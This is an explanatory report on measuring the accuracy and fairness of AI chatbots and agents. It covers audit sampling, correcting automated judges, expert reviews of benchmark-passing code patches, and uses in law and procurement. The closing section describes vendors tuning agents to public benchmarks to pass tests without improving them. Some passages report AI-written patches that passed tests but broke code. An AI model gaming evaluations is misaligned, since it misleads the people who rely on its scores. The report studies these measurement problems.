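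| Method | Failed steps found | Root causes correctly identified |
|---|---|---|
| Judge only the final output | 41% | – |
| Judge each step separately | 67% | 38% |
| AgentEval | 89% | 72% |

Agreement with experts on step quality was high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.84 overall and 0.76 on failed steps. Two experts agreed on the root cause in 81% of cases, so 72% is close to what a person could be expected to achieve. When the researchers replaced the supposed root cause with a correct output in 30 failed runs, later steps improved in 26. Accuracy was lower on outside benchmarks, at 55–61% on tau-bench and 52% on SWE-bench. The method is also less suited to agents that run long loops or work in parallel, because the software can't easily reconstruct the dependencies between steps.

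Careful reviewers can choose different steps in the same failed run because they are answering different questions. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had a language model find the earliest fault that led to the failure in each of 95 failed runs by multi-agent systems. The median fault came 18% of the way through the run. Human reviewers had already labelled 88 of these runs with the step whose correction would have prevented the failure, and the model chose an earlier step in 37 of them. Both labels could be right if correcting the later step would still have saved the run. But only one model reviewed each run, so its mistakes may explain some of the differences.

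According to the same review, 72% of the failed runs contained evidence against the mistake before the failure, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. A developer could respond by adding a separate check that compares the agent's assumptions with its tool outputs.

Sometimes the fault lies outside the agents' decisions. Wang and colleagues searched the logs of 58 failed runs from one system and found that in 26 of them, a content filter had stopped the coordinating agent. The surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had written. Human labelers mostly blamed one of the other agents, so a developer who relied on their labels would have tried to fix the wrong component.

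## Estimating accuracy from an audited sample

Most of the measures so far require knowing which outputs were right. Benchmarks come with answer keys, but nobody has marked the thousands of replies a shop's chatbot sends each week. The shop has to estimate the chatbot's error rate from a sample that reviewers check.

### Drawing the sample

The evaluator starts by defining the population, such as every reply the chatbot sent in October, and then draws replies from it at random. Reviewers mark each one correct or incorrect under a written definition of an error. The share they mark correct is the estimate of accuracy. For accuracy p and a sample of n replies, the 95% margin of error is about:

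1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

With 90% accuracy and 400 checked replies, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points. Halving it would take four times as many replies. The size of the population hardly matters, so a sample of 400 is about as informative for 2 million replies as for 20,000. If a reviewer needs six minutes per reply, checking all 400 takes 40 hours.

Comparing groups requires more reviewing. If the 400 replies are split evenly between two groups and accuracy is about 90% in both, the margin of error for the difference between them is about 6 points. Reducing that to 3 points takes about 770 replies from each group, nearly four times as many in total.

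The formula also assumes that the replies are independent. Replies from the same conversation, like repeated runs of one task, usually aren't, so it is safer to sample whole conversations and count each as one unit.

Random sampling often draws too few cases from small groups. Suppose 90% of the chatbot's replies are in English and 10% are in Spanish. A random sample of 400 would contain about 40 Spanish replies. If 80% of Spanish replies are correct, the margin of error for Spanish would be about 12 points. In stratified sampling, the evaluator draws separately from each group. With 200 replies in each language, the margin for Spanish falls to between 5 and 6 points.

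The evaluator then has to weight the results by each language's real share. If English replies are 95% accurate and Spanish replies are 80% accurate, overall accuracy is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 80%, or 93.5%. The simple average over the 400 checked replies would be 87.5%. Oversampling Spanish improves the estimate for Spanish but widens the overall margin of error from 2.4 points to 2.8.

### Cases that someone complained about

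A shop cannot reliably estimate its chatbot's error rate from customer complaints alone, even though these reach its staff anyway. Suppose the chatbot sends 10,000 replies and 1,000 are wrong, a true error rate of 10%. If customers complain about 20% of the wrong replies and 1% of the right ones, the shop receives 290 complaints, of which 200 are justified. In that case, 69% of the replies that drew complaints are wrong, and only 2.9% of all replies led to a complaint.

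Complaints can be even more misleading when comparing groups. If group B's customers complain half as often as group A's when a reply is wrong, complaint counts will make the chatbot look better for group B than it is. Some errors lead to hardly any complaints. The customer with the broken headphones never learned about the rule on faulty goods, so they had no reason to complain.

Complaints are still a good way to find rare kinds of failure that a sample of 400 would probably miss. The shop can use them without distorting its estimate by treating the replies that drew complaints as a separate stratum. It reviews all 290 of these, draws a random sample from the other 9,710 replies, and weights each stratum's result by its share of the 10,000 replies.

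### Cheaper and shared audits of groups

An outside auditor often has to pay for every query it sends to a system. *Audit Me If You Can* (Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues, 2026) presents a method meant to reduce that cost by choosing which texts to query. It estimates the difference in AUROC between two groups for a system that scores texts, such as a hate speech filter. The auditor starts with a small stratified sample. The software then trains two small language models to reproduce the scores seen so far, one with the largest AUROC gap between the groups that it can find and the other with the smallest. The auditor next queries the texts on which the two models disagree most, and repeats the process until the two gaps are close together.

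In a test of a filter on about 50,000 online comments, the method needed 144 queries to bring its average error below 0.02, while stratified sampling needed 5,956. The researchers had deliberately biased the filter, giving it a large gap of about 0.14. In a test of GPT-4.1-mini on biographies, where the gap was at most 0.045, the method needed 340 queries and stratified sampling needed 1,748. With a looser error target of 0.05, they needed 148 and 212, but that comparison means little because an auditor who reported no gap without sending any queries would also have met the target.

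The method reduces the number of queries but not the reviewers' work, because the auditor must already know the correct label and the group for every text. It also requires a numerical score from the system, so it suits filters and ranking tools better than chatbots that write free text.

Several auditors can also share the work. In *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026), auditors such as hospitals or employers test the same model on their own private cases. Each auditor shares only four counts: the number of cases from each group and the number in each group that received a positive decision. These counts are enough to calculate demographic parity.

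The auditors need to add up their counts rather than average their separate results. Suppose one auditor tests a refund agent on simple claims, 90 from group A and 10 from group B, and the agent pays 90% in each group. Another tests it on hard claims, 10 from group A and 90 from group B, and the agent pays 30% in each. Neither auditor sees a gap, but across both audits the agent paid 84% of group A's claims and 36% of group B's. These pooled rates are the correct ones for demographic parity. The gap arises entirely because group A's claims were mostly simple and group B's mostly hard, so the auditors would learn more if they also shared counts by type of claim.

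Sharing counts also makes cheating possible, because auditors can't see the cases behind each other's numbers. In a simulation with 20 honest auditors, two dishonest ones were enough to move the estimated gap from 23 percentage points into the range that counted as fair. To limit this, Biswas and colleagues run the audit in rounds with a fixed number of queries and give less weight to auditors whose counts are inconsistent with their own earlier ones. With this defence, a clearly unfair model never passed, even when 49% of the auditors were dishonest. The defence worked less well for models close to the threshold. It also assumes that dishonest auditors don't coordinate, which seems unlikely to hold if the same company is paying them.

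### Correcting an automated judge

An automated judge can score all of the shop's replies for less than reviewers would charge for a few hundred, but it makes mistakes. Its sensitivity is the share of correct replies that it passes, and its specificity is the share of incorrect replies that it fails. The replies it passes include correct ones that it recognised and incorrect ones that it missed:

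raw pass rate = accuracy × sensitivity + (1 − accuracy) × (1 − specificity)

Solving this for accuracy gives:

accuracy = (raw pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for medical screening tests, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for automated judges. If a judge passes 80% of the chatbot's replies and has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.70, the estimated accuracy is (0.80 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.50/0.65, or about 77%. If 769 of 1,000 replies are correct, the judge should pass about 731 of the correct ones and 69 of the 231 incorrect ones, for a total of 800, which matches the 80% pass rate.

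For this judge, the raw rate is too high when true accuracy is below about 86% and too low above that. It also understates improvements. If the chatbot improves from 50% to 90% accuracy, the raw rate rises only from 62.5% to 88.5%, which is 26 points instead of 40. The change in the raw rate equals the true change multiplied by the formula's denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is known as Youden's J and is 0.65 here.

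The shop has to estimate sensitivity and specificity by having reviewers check some of the replies that the judge scored. Researchers call these replies a calibration set, although they have nothing to do with stated confidence. If the judge scored n replies, and reviewers checked m₁ correct and m₀ incorrect ones, the margin of error is about:

1.96 × √[raw(1 − raw)/n + (1 − accuracy)² × specificity(1 − specificity)/m₀ + accuracy² × sensitivity(1 − sensitivity)/m₁] / J

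Suppose the judge scores 10,000 replies and reviewers check 200 others drawn at random, of which 154 are correct. The margin is about 6 points, so accuracy is probably between 71% and 83%. If the shop ignored the judge's mistakes, it would report 80% with a margin of less than one point and miss the true value. In a simulation with a similar judge, Lee and colleagues found that intervals that ignored these mistakes almost never contained the true accuracy, except where the judge's two kinds of error cancelled out.

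The interval is wider for a weak judge because the formula divides by J. A judge that guesses passes correct and incorrect replies equally often, so its J is zero and its raw rate contains no information about accuracy. If sensitivity and specificity are both 0.60, J is 0.20, and dividing by it multiplies every sampling error by five. With the same 200 reviewed replies, the margin would be about 34 points.

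### Prediction-powered inference

Another method, prediction-powered inference, doesn't require sensitivity or specificity. The evaluator calculates the judge's average error on the replies that reviewers checked and subtracts it from the judge's average on the rest. If the judge passes 160 of the 200 reviewed replies and reviewers pass 154, the judge's pass rate is 3 points too high, so a rate of 80% on the rest becomes 77%. Luong and Sanyal's judge gave undeserved credit in 7 of the 50 cases that an expert checked. If those cases were a random sample, the judge's overall rate should come down by 14 points, give or take about 10.

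A refined version called PPI++ adjusts how much the judge counts:

estimate = reviewers' average + λ × (judge's average on unreviewed replies − judge's average on reviewed replies)

The method is ordinary prediction-powered inference when λ is 1 and does not use the judge when λ is 0. The evaluator chooses the λ that gives the narrowest interval, and this λ is lower for weaker judges.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares these methods and gives formulas for their precision. The table applies the formulas to the example, with a true accuracy of 77%, 200 reviewed replies and 10,000 others that only the judge has scored. Each figure is a 95% margin of error in percentage points.

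| Method | Sensitivity 0.95, specificity 0.70 | Sensitivity 0.60, specificity 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers alone | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| Sensitivity and specificity correction | 6.3 | 34 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 4.6 | 8.3 |
| PPI++ | 4.3 | 5.8 |

With the better judge, PPI++ is as precise as having reviewers check about 370 replies instead of 200. With the weaker judge, it barely improves precision, but doesn't reduce it. With either judge, the sensitivity and specificity correction is less precise than simply averaging the 200 human verdicts. Chen and colleagues prove that, in large samples, prediction-powered inference is always more precise than that correction.

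Ordinary prediction-powered inference beats the reviewers alone only if the judge seldom disagrees with them. When the judge has scored a very large number of replies, the condition is:

disagreement rate − (average error)² < accuracy × (1 − accuracy)

The right-hand side is 18% when accuracy is 77%, but 9% when accuracy is 90%. A judge therefore has to be more accurate to help evaluate a good system than a mediocre one. Current judges can fall well short on matters of taste. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 agreed with people's preferences in 68% of about 55,000 comparisons between two chatbot answers. The right-hand side cannot exceed 25%, so a judge that disagrees in 32% of cases would usually make a win rate estimate less precise. The paper proposes training a classifier to predict where the judge and people will agree, and using the judge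 only for those comparisons.

Lee and colleagues calculate when their correction beats human review alone. If a judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be at least about 85%, and even at 90% the correction helps only when true accuracy is between 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on pairs of answers, was good enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on another benchmark, AlpacaEval. An evaluator who can pay for a few hundred human reviews should therefore check that the judge improves the estimate before designing an audit that relies on it.

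### Reusing one set of reviews for several models

Unlike prediction-powered inference, the sensitivity and specificity correction can remain valid when a system's accuracy changes. Suppose the shop calibrated its judge on an old chatbot that was right 50% of the time and now uses the same reviews for a new one that is right 77% of the time. The judge passed 62.5% of the old replies, which was 12.5 points too high. Prediction-powered inference would subtract those 12.5 points from the new raw rate of 80% and give 67.5%, which is 9.5 points too low. The sensitivity and specificity formula still gives 77%, because sensitivity and specificity don't depend on how many replies are correct. Lee and colleagues confirmed this pattern in simulations.

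Having reviewers check one model's answers and applying the result to every other model could save money, but it only works if the judge grades all the models equally well. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this on mathematics and biology questions from MMLU-Pro, with Mistral Large judging answers from two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The table shows Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

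| | Mathematics | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Raw judge scores | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Sensitivity and specificity correction, shared reviews | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Same correction, separate reviews for each model | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| PPI++, separate reviews for each model | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |

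In biology, Gemma was better than Qwen, but the raw scores put it well behind, and the shared correction more than doubled the error. The judge's J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and only 0.09 for Gemma's, so the judge could barely distinguish Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. The correction divides by J, which magnifies any mismatch between the models. A second judge, Gemma 4 31B, gave the same wrong ranking.

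PPI++ was the only method to put Gemma clearly ahead in biology, but it overstated the lead, and its interval narrowly excluded the true value. With a judge this weak, the estimate depends heavily on the reviewed questions, so an unlucky sample may explain the error.

The mathematics result is more worrying in practice, because a routine check would not have prevented the error. J was 0.40 for Gemma and 0.52 for Qwen, a difference that could be due to chance, yet the shared correction showed a clear win for Qwen when the models were practically tied. A small difference in J therefore doesn't show that sharing a correction is safe. Fiedler recommends reporting sensitivity, specificity and J for each model, with intervals, and treating a difference in J as a warning.

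The judge's prompt can change its error rates too. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) kept a set of answers fixed and varied only the graded examples in the judge's instructions. When most of the examples were acceptances, measured accuracy rose by 26.8 points on one question-answering benchmark and 15.6 on another, but the judge did not agree with people any more than before. When most were rejections, the judge stayed close to the human consensus. The paper recommends balancing the examples and averaging over at least four sets of them. A team that edits its judge's prompt should have reviewers check a new sample, because the old estimates of sensitivity and specificity may no longer apply.

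### How a judge can create a group gap

The same problem arises when an evaluator compares user groups instead of models. Suppose the chatbot is right 80% of the time for both groups. The judge's specificity is 0.80 for both, but its sensitivity is 0.95 for group A and 0.85 for group B, perhaps because it sometimes marks correct replies in group B's dialect as wrong.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
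| True accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Correct replies passed | 0.80 × 0.95 = 76% | 0.80 × 0.85 = 68% |
| Incorrect replies passed | 0.20 × 0.20 = 4% | 0.20 × 0.20 = 4% |
| **Raw pass rate** | 80% | 72% |

The judge's scores show an 8-point gap that doesn't exist. Correcting both rates with the average sensitivity of 0.90 widens the gap, to 86% for group A and 74% for group B, because dividing by J magnifies the mismatch, as it did with Fiedler's two models. Using each group's own sensitivity gives 80% for both.

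A judge's errors can also hide a real gap between groups. Suppose the chatbot is right only 70% of the time for group B, and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.95 but a specificity of 0.55 for that group. The judge will then pass 80% of group B's replies, the same share as for group A, even though group B gets wrong answers 1.5 times as often.

An evaluator who wants to compare groups therefore needs reviewed replies from each one. In the example with the false gap, reviewers checking 200 replies per group could alone measure the difference to within about 8 points. Applying prediction-powered inference separately to each group would reduce that margin to about 7 points. Neither is precise enough to rule out a gap of 5 points, so measuring small disparities requires much larger audits, with or without a judge. Running the judge on more replies hardly helps, because most of the uncertainty comes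 from the reviewed ones.

### Code that passed its tests

Expert audits of real output show how much an easily computed measure can differ from the one that matters. In *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the nonprofit evaluator METR asked four maintainers of open-source projects to review 296 AI-written patches for 95 problems in SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark's tests had passed 265 of the patches. The maintainers decided whether they would accept each patch into their project, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written it.

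The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted. They accepted only 68% of these, which shows how much such decisions vary. METR divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68 to adjust for this. The adjusted rates were on average 24 percentage points below the benchmark scores, compared with 35 before the adjustment. METR estimates that about half of the patches that passed the tests were not good enough to accept. Some of the rejected patches had poor style, but others broke other code or failed to solve the problem.

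Dividing by 0.68 is the same as applying the judge correction with a sensitivity of 0.68 and a specificity of 1. It assumes that maintainers sometimes reject good patches but never accept bad ones. METR's figures imply that maintainers accepted roughly 37% of the AI patches that had passed the tests, which the adjustment raises to about 55%. If maintainers also accepted 10% of bad patches, the adjusted figure would be about 47%. The 0.68 baseline comes from only 47 human patches, so it has a margin of error of about 13 points, which METR's intervals leave out. The true share of acceptable patches could therefore be noticeably above or below half, but it is unlikely to be close to 100%.

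In its main analysis, METR counted every patch that failed the tests as unacceptable, although some of the benchmark's tests reject valid solutions. This assumption probably had little effect on the result, because maintainers reviewed 31 failed patches covering 27 problems and found a wrongly rejected patch for only one problem.

METR points out that the comparison with human patches is not quite fair to the models, because a human developer usually revises a patch after feedback, while the models had one attempt. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the gap may be a different size now. The project covered only three of the benchmark's 12 code repositories, but the gap appeared in all three.

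### News answers checked by journalists

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC ran a much larger audit. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. A total of 271 journalists rated 2,709 answers without being told which assistant had written them. They found at least one significant issue, meaning one serious enough to mislead a reader or have a similar effect, in 45% of answers. Problems with sources affected 31% of answers, inaccuracies 20%, and missing context 14%.

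The ranking of the assistants depends on which errors count. Gemini did by far the worst overall, with significant issues in 76% of answers, compared with 30–37% for the others. Almost all of that came from sourcing, such as claims that the cited page didn't support or answers with no direct sources. On the separate question about factual accuracy, which excluded quotations, Gemini had the fewest significant issues:

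| | Any significant issue | Sourcing | Factual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% |
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% |

The 45% applies to these 30 questions, not to all news questions. The organisers started from popular searches and kept the questions that the most broadcasters had covered. They also told the assistants to use the broadcaster's own sources where possible, which few users would do. If the 2,709 answers were a random sample, the margin of error would be about 2 points. But the rate of significant issues other than sourcing ranged from 9% for a question about the World Cup to 48% for one about a trade war, so a different set of 30 questions could have changed the result by more than 2 points.

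The organisers' checks may also have affected the rate. Each broadcaster's team rechecked every significant issue its journalists had reported, to make sure the evidence supported it. This removes false alarms but doesn't find problems in answers the journalists had passed. Such a check can make the estimate less accurate. In the earlier example, the judge fails 200 of 1,000 replies, and about 38 of those 200 are correct. If reviewers rechecked only the failed replies, they would raise the pass rate from 80% to about 84%, further from the true 77%.

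Broadcasters also have a stake in the result because they compete with AI assistants for readers, and their report calls for regulators to act. Hiding the assistants' names prevents raters from favouring one over another, but they could still be too strict with all of them. An independent second rating of some of the answers would help show how much this affects the results.

The BBC had run a smaller version of the study a few months earlier, and the BBC's rate of significant issues fell from 51% in that study to 37% in the second. Some of this drop could be due to easier questions. Researchers had to choose the second study's questions further in advance, so the questions were less likely to cover fast-moving stories, which assistants are known to handle badly. In July 2026 the EBU was still citing the 45% figure at a United Nations event, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for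 AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). By then the answers were more than a year old, and companies had replaced several of the models that produced them.

### When reviewers make mistakes

Every method in this section treats the reviewers' verdicts as correct, but reviewers miss errors and sometimes flag correct answers. An evaluator can measure how often reviewers make these mistakes by mixing in cases with a known answer, as METR did with patches that projects had already accepted. A shop could also plant 50 replies that each contain a known mistake. If reviewers catch 40, they miss about 20% of errors, so an observed error rate of 8% suggests a true rate of about 10%. This calculation assumes that reviewers never flag correct replies and that real mistakes are as easy to spot as planted ones.

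Two reviewers can also check the same replies separately. Suppose one finds 20 errors, the other finds 24, and 16 are on both lists. The second reviewer found 16 of the first reviewer's 20 errors, or 80%. If the second reviewer catches 80% of all errors, the 24 they found imply a total of 30. Together they found 28, so about two errors are probably still undetected. Ecologists use the same reasoning to estimate animal populations from repeated trapping. The estimate is too low if some errors are hard for both reviewers to spot, such as when a reply leaves out a rule neither of them knows about.

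## Using the measures in law, procurement and release decisions

A shop that estimates its chatbot's accuracy at 77% still has to decide whether that is good enough. Regulators, public buyers and developers face the same decision, and few laws or purchasing guides give them a threshold. Most require some measurement but let the organisation choose the measure, the threshold or both.

### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

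Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, education and credit assessment. Providers must design these systems to reach "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. They must also declare the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. The Act sets no minimum accuracy and prescribes no metric. Article 9 requires providers to test against metrics and thresholds defined in advance, but lets them choose both.

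In *ComplianceAtlas*, Driouich, Cao and colleagues (2026) list ways companies can fall short of these duties. One is to use a metric that doesn't suit the system, such as applying an error formula for numerical predictions to generated text. Another is to measure accuracy without setting an absolute threshold for acceptance. They read the duties as requiring more than "better than baseline", because a system can outperform a weak baseline and still perform poorly.

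Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, argue that Article 15 of the EU AI Act is poorly suited to agents. Measuring accuracy requires a standard for what is correct, but an agent that allocates scarce housing assistance has to balance efficiency, equity and local priorities, so no single decision is clearly right. Evaluators usually measure consistency as variation in accuracy over time, so it has the same problem. Robustness suits agents better, but the Act treats it mainly as resistance to technical faults, with backups and fail-safes as remedies. An agent may pursue its goal in an unintended way without any technical fault.

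The objection is convincing for housing decisions but weaker for agents whose work ends in something a reviewer can check, such as a refund of the right amount. An evaluator can also measure some aspects of consistency, such as an agent's instability floor, without knowing the right answer. Article 15 allows such measures, but its greater weakness may be that a provider can declare only the most flattering one.

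These duties don't apply yet. An amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed them for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. For high-risk systems in products such as medical devices and machinery, they start on 2 August 2028. Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the digital omnibus* explains that both dates will apply whether or not the technical standards are ready.

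Most of the standards are unfinished. According to Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, the European committee had published its quality management standard by July 2026 but was still drafting those on risk management, bias and datasets. A separate draft, prEN 18229-4, covers accuracy and isn't specific to any sector. DIN, Germany's standards body, gives the project's start date as 4 August 2026 in its *AI trustworthiness framework*.

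According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider that follows a published standard is presumed compliant only after the Commission has reviewed the standard and listed it in the EU's Official Journal. To save time, the European standards bodies decided in October 2025 to skip the final vote on AI standards that pass their public enquiry. They will leave comments from the enquiry until the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). If the accuracy standard takes this route, its first edition could contain faults that reviewers have already pointed out.

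### Accuracy in data protection law

European data protection law has its own accuracy principle, which concerns personal data. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office has consulted on how the principle applies to generative models, and considers that a model's purpose determines how accurate its output must be. Li and colleagues describe similar guidance elsewhere. A report for the European Data Protection Board separates an agent's accuracy on the whole task from its accuracy at each step. The Swedish authority recommends letting models look up documents, setting confidence thresholds and having people review the output.

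An average error rate can't settle a complaint under this principle. Li and colleagues cite a Norwegian man who asked ChatGPT about himself and was falsely told that he had murdered his children. The chatbot's accuracy on other questions doesn't correct that false statement. A company therefore needs both a low error rate and a way to correct individual errors.

### The four-fifths rule

US federal agencies adopted the four-fifths rule in 1978 as a rough test for discrimination in hiring. An employer divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate, and a result below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. If an employer selects 50% of applicants from group A and 38% from group B, the ratio is 0.38/0.50, or 0.76, which fails the test. In April 2025 the president ordered federal agencies to give adverse-impact cases low priority, but applicants can still sue under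 the Civil Rights Act.

With few applicants, the result can depend on one person. If each group had 50 applicants, the employer in this example selected 25 from group A and 19 from group B. Selecting one more person from group B would raise the ratio to exactly 0.8, which would pass.

The table shows how often chance would give the wrong result. In the middle column, applicants from both groups have a 50% chance of being selected by the employer's process. In the last column, the chance is 50% for one group and 38% for the other.

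| Applicants per group | Equal groups appear to fail | True ratio of 0.76 appears to pass |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 26% | 41% |
| 200 | 3% | 33% |
| 1,000 | Almost never | 16% |

False alarms are more common when selection is rare. With 200 applicants per group and a 10% selection rate in both, the ratio would fall below 0.8 about 45% of the time. False alarms are also more common when there are more groups, as in AgentFairBench. With six equal groups of 200 and a 50% selection rate, at least one would fail about 22% of the time. The federal guidelines allow agencies to disregard a low ratio based on small numbers, and to act on a ratio above 0.8 if the difference is statistically and practically significant.

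Even with unlimited data, the ratio can hide large differences in rejection rates. If an agent approves 98% of one group and 80% of another, the ratio is 0.82, which passes, although the agent rejects the second group ten times as often. The ratio also doesn't measure whether the decisions are right. The refund classifier from the first section scores 0.65, while a perfect classifier would score 0.83 on the same claims. The rule therefore works better as a reason to investigate than as a final verdict.

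### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires some employers to calculate and publish these ratios. It covers automated tools that substantially assist or replace human decisions about hiring or promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool.

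The auditor calculates selection rates and ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. If the tool gives scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median. Auditors may leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data, which reduces false alarms but means nobody checks how the tool treats those groups. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.40 and still comply.

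Few employers have published audit reports or notices to candidates. In *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), student investigators checked 391 employers and found reports from 18 and notices from 13. A missing report doesn't prove a violation, because the employer may not use an automated hiring tool or may have decided that its tool falls outside the law's definition, and an outsider usually can't tell which.

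The New York State Comptroller's December 2025 audit gives stronger evidence of weak enforcement. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The department relied largely on complaints, but the city's helpline misdirected three-quarters of the auditors' test calls about these tools.

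### Requirements for public services and healthcare

Public bodies that buy agents often look to benchmarks for evidence. In *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) used research on public administration to set criteria for these benchmarks. A benchmark should test linked tasks that form a process, use realistic tasks and data, cover work specific to the public sector, and report cost and fairness. They then used a language model to check more than 1,300 papers on agent benchmarks against these criteria.

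No benchmark met all the criteria. Only 1.9% of the papers reported a fairness measure, 20.7% reported cost, and just one paper reported both. Eight benchmarks tested whole processes relevant to the public sector, in areas such as court administration and logistics.

In a sample of papers labelled by both the model and the researchers, their labels agreed poorly on which benchmarks tested a process. Rystrøm and colleagues argue that this doesn't threaten their conclusion because the model was generally more lenient than people. But it was stricter about public-sector relevance (15% of papers against 24%) and slightly stricter about cost, so it could have missed a suitable benchmark. It probably didn't miss many, because so few of the papers reported fairness.

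Healthcare has a more detailed list of measures but few thresholds. The *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework* from the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a US industry group, recommends dozens of measures for agents. They include the share of tasks an agent completes without breaking a policy, variation between repeated runs, and whether positive decisions are equally reliable for different groups. CHAI describes its numbers as reference points from the literature and advises organisations to set thresholds against a local baseline.

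According to many entries, the cited study doesn't support a threshold that a reader might expect. For example, the source cited for a measure of abandoned phone calls doesn't measure abandoned calls. In another entry, none of 16 agents scored above 60% on a safety benchmark, and CHAI warns against treating 60% as a target. These caveats help buyers, because a precise number with a citation can look better supported than it is.

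CHAI's treatment of handoffs to staff is also worth copying. It counts a handoff as a failure only when the agent could not do something it should have managed, not when a policy requires the handoff or the agent is rightly unsure. A hospital that tried only to minimise handoffs would reward agents for keeping cases they should pass on.

### A release decision for a benefits-advice agent

Suppose a city wants an agent to answer residents' questions about welfare benefits. Half the questions are in English and half in Spanish. The agent can't approve or refuse a claim, but bad advice could stop someone from applying.

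The city begins with a pilot in which the agent drafts replies and caseworkers check them before sending. The pilot supplies real questions that the vendor has never seen. A reply counts as wrong if what it says or omits would mislead the resident about what they can claim, how much, or by when. An error is serious if it would cost the resident money, as when the agent tells an eligible person not to apply.

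The city sets its thresholds before seeing any results. It chooses 90% for accuracy because reviewers who checked caseworkers' own replies, without knowing who had written them, found 90% correct. The other thresholds reflect how much risk the city will accept. The ranges are 95% intervals.

| Measure | Data | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in English | 300 random pilot questions | Lower limit of at least 90% | 94% (91% to 97%): pass |
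| Accuracy in Spanish | 300 random pilot questions | Lower limit of at least 90% | 91% (88% to 94%): not shown |
| Serious errors | The same 600 questions | Upper limit of at most 1% | One error, upper limit 0.8%: pass |
| Correct in all of five runs | 100 new cases written by caseworkers | At least 90 cases | 84 cases: fail |
| Effect of the resident's name on whether the agent advises applying | 500 matched pairs | Gap of less than 5 points either way | 0.8 points (−1.7 to +3.3): pass |

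If the agent will pass questions to staff based on its confidence, the city also needs to check calibration separately in each language.

The results for English accuracy and repeated runs can both be right, even though they seem to conflict, if the agent is unreliable on only a few kinds of question. Suppose 15 of the 100 written cases involve irregular income, and the agent fails 11 of them. It passes 80 of the other 85, or 94%. The city could send questions about irregular income to staff and release the agent for the rest. It should first repeat the test on new cases, because removing the worst category after seeing the results will almost always improve the score.

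The Spanish result is harder to resolve. If true accuracy is 91%, the city would have to review about 3,100 replies to show that accuracy exceeds 90%. Improving the Spanish replies would probably be a better use of the caseworkers' time. Until the replies improve, caseworkers can keep checking them before sending them, but Spanish speakers will wait longer for an answer. The city should measure that delay, because it is also a difference in service between groups.

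The city should set rules in advance for other conflicts between measures. If an automated judge passes 96% of Spanish replies and caseworkers pass 91%, the city should use the caseworkers' figure. It should also give a local audit more weight than the vendor's benchmark score. The city should repeat the audit after major updates and at regular intervals, since both the agent and the questions can change.

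### Single scores

If the city had averaged the first four results in the table, using the share of replies without serious errors (99.8%) as the serious-error result, the agent would have scored 92 out of 100. It would have passed a threshold of 90, even though it failed one requirement and hadn't met another.

Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, call aggregation "itself a form of concealment" but accept that people choosing between systems need some way to rank them. A buyer with ten bids could first reject every agent that misses a minimum requirement, then rank the rest by cost or average accuracy. That way, a low price could not make up for serious errors.

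### Gaming and unrepresentative tests

A vendor can pass a test without improving its product. *How can we best evaluate agentic AI?* (Tabassi, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop of more than 40 experts, describes this as an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. For example, a developer can tune an agent to a public benchmark.

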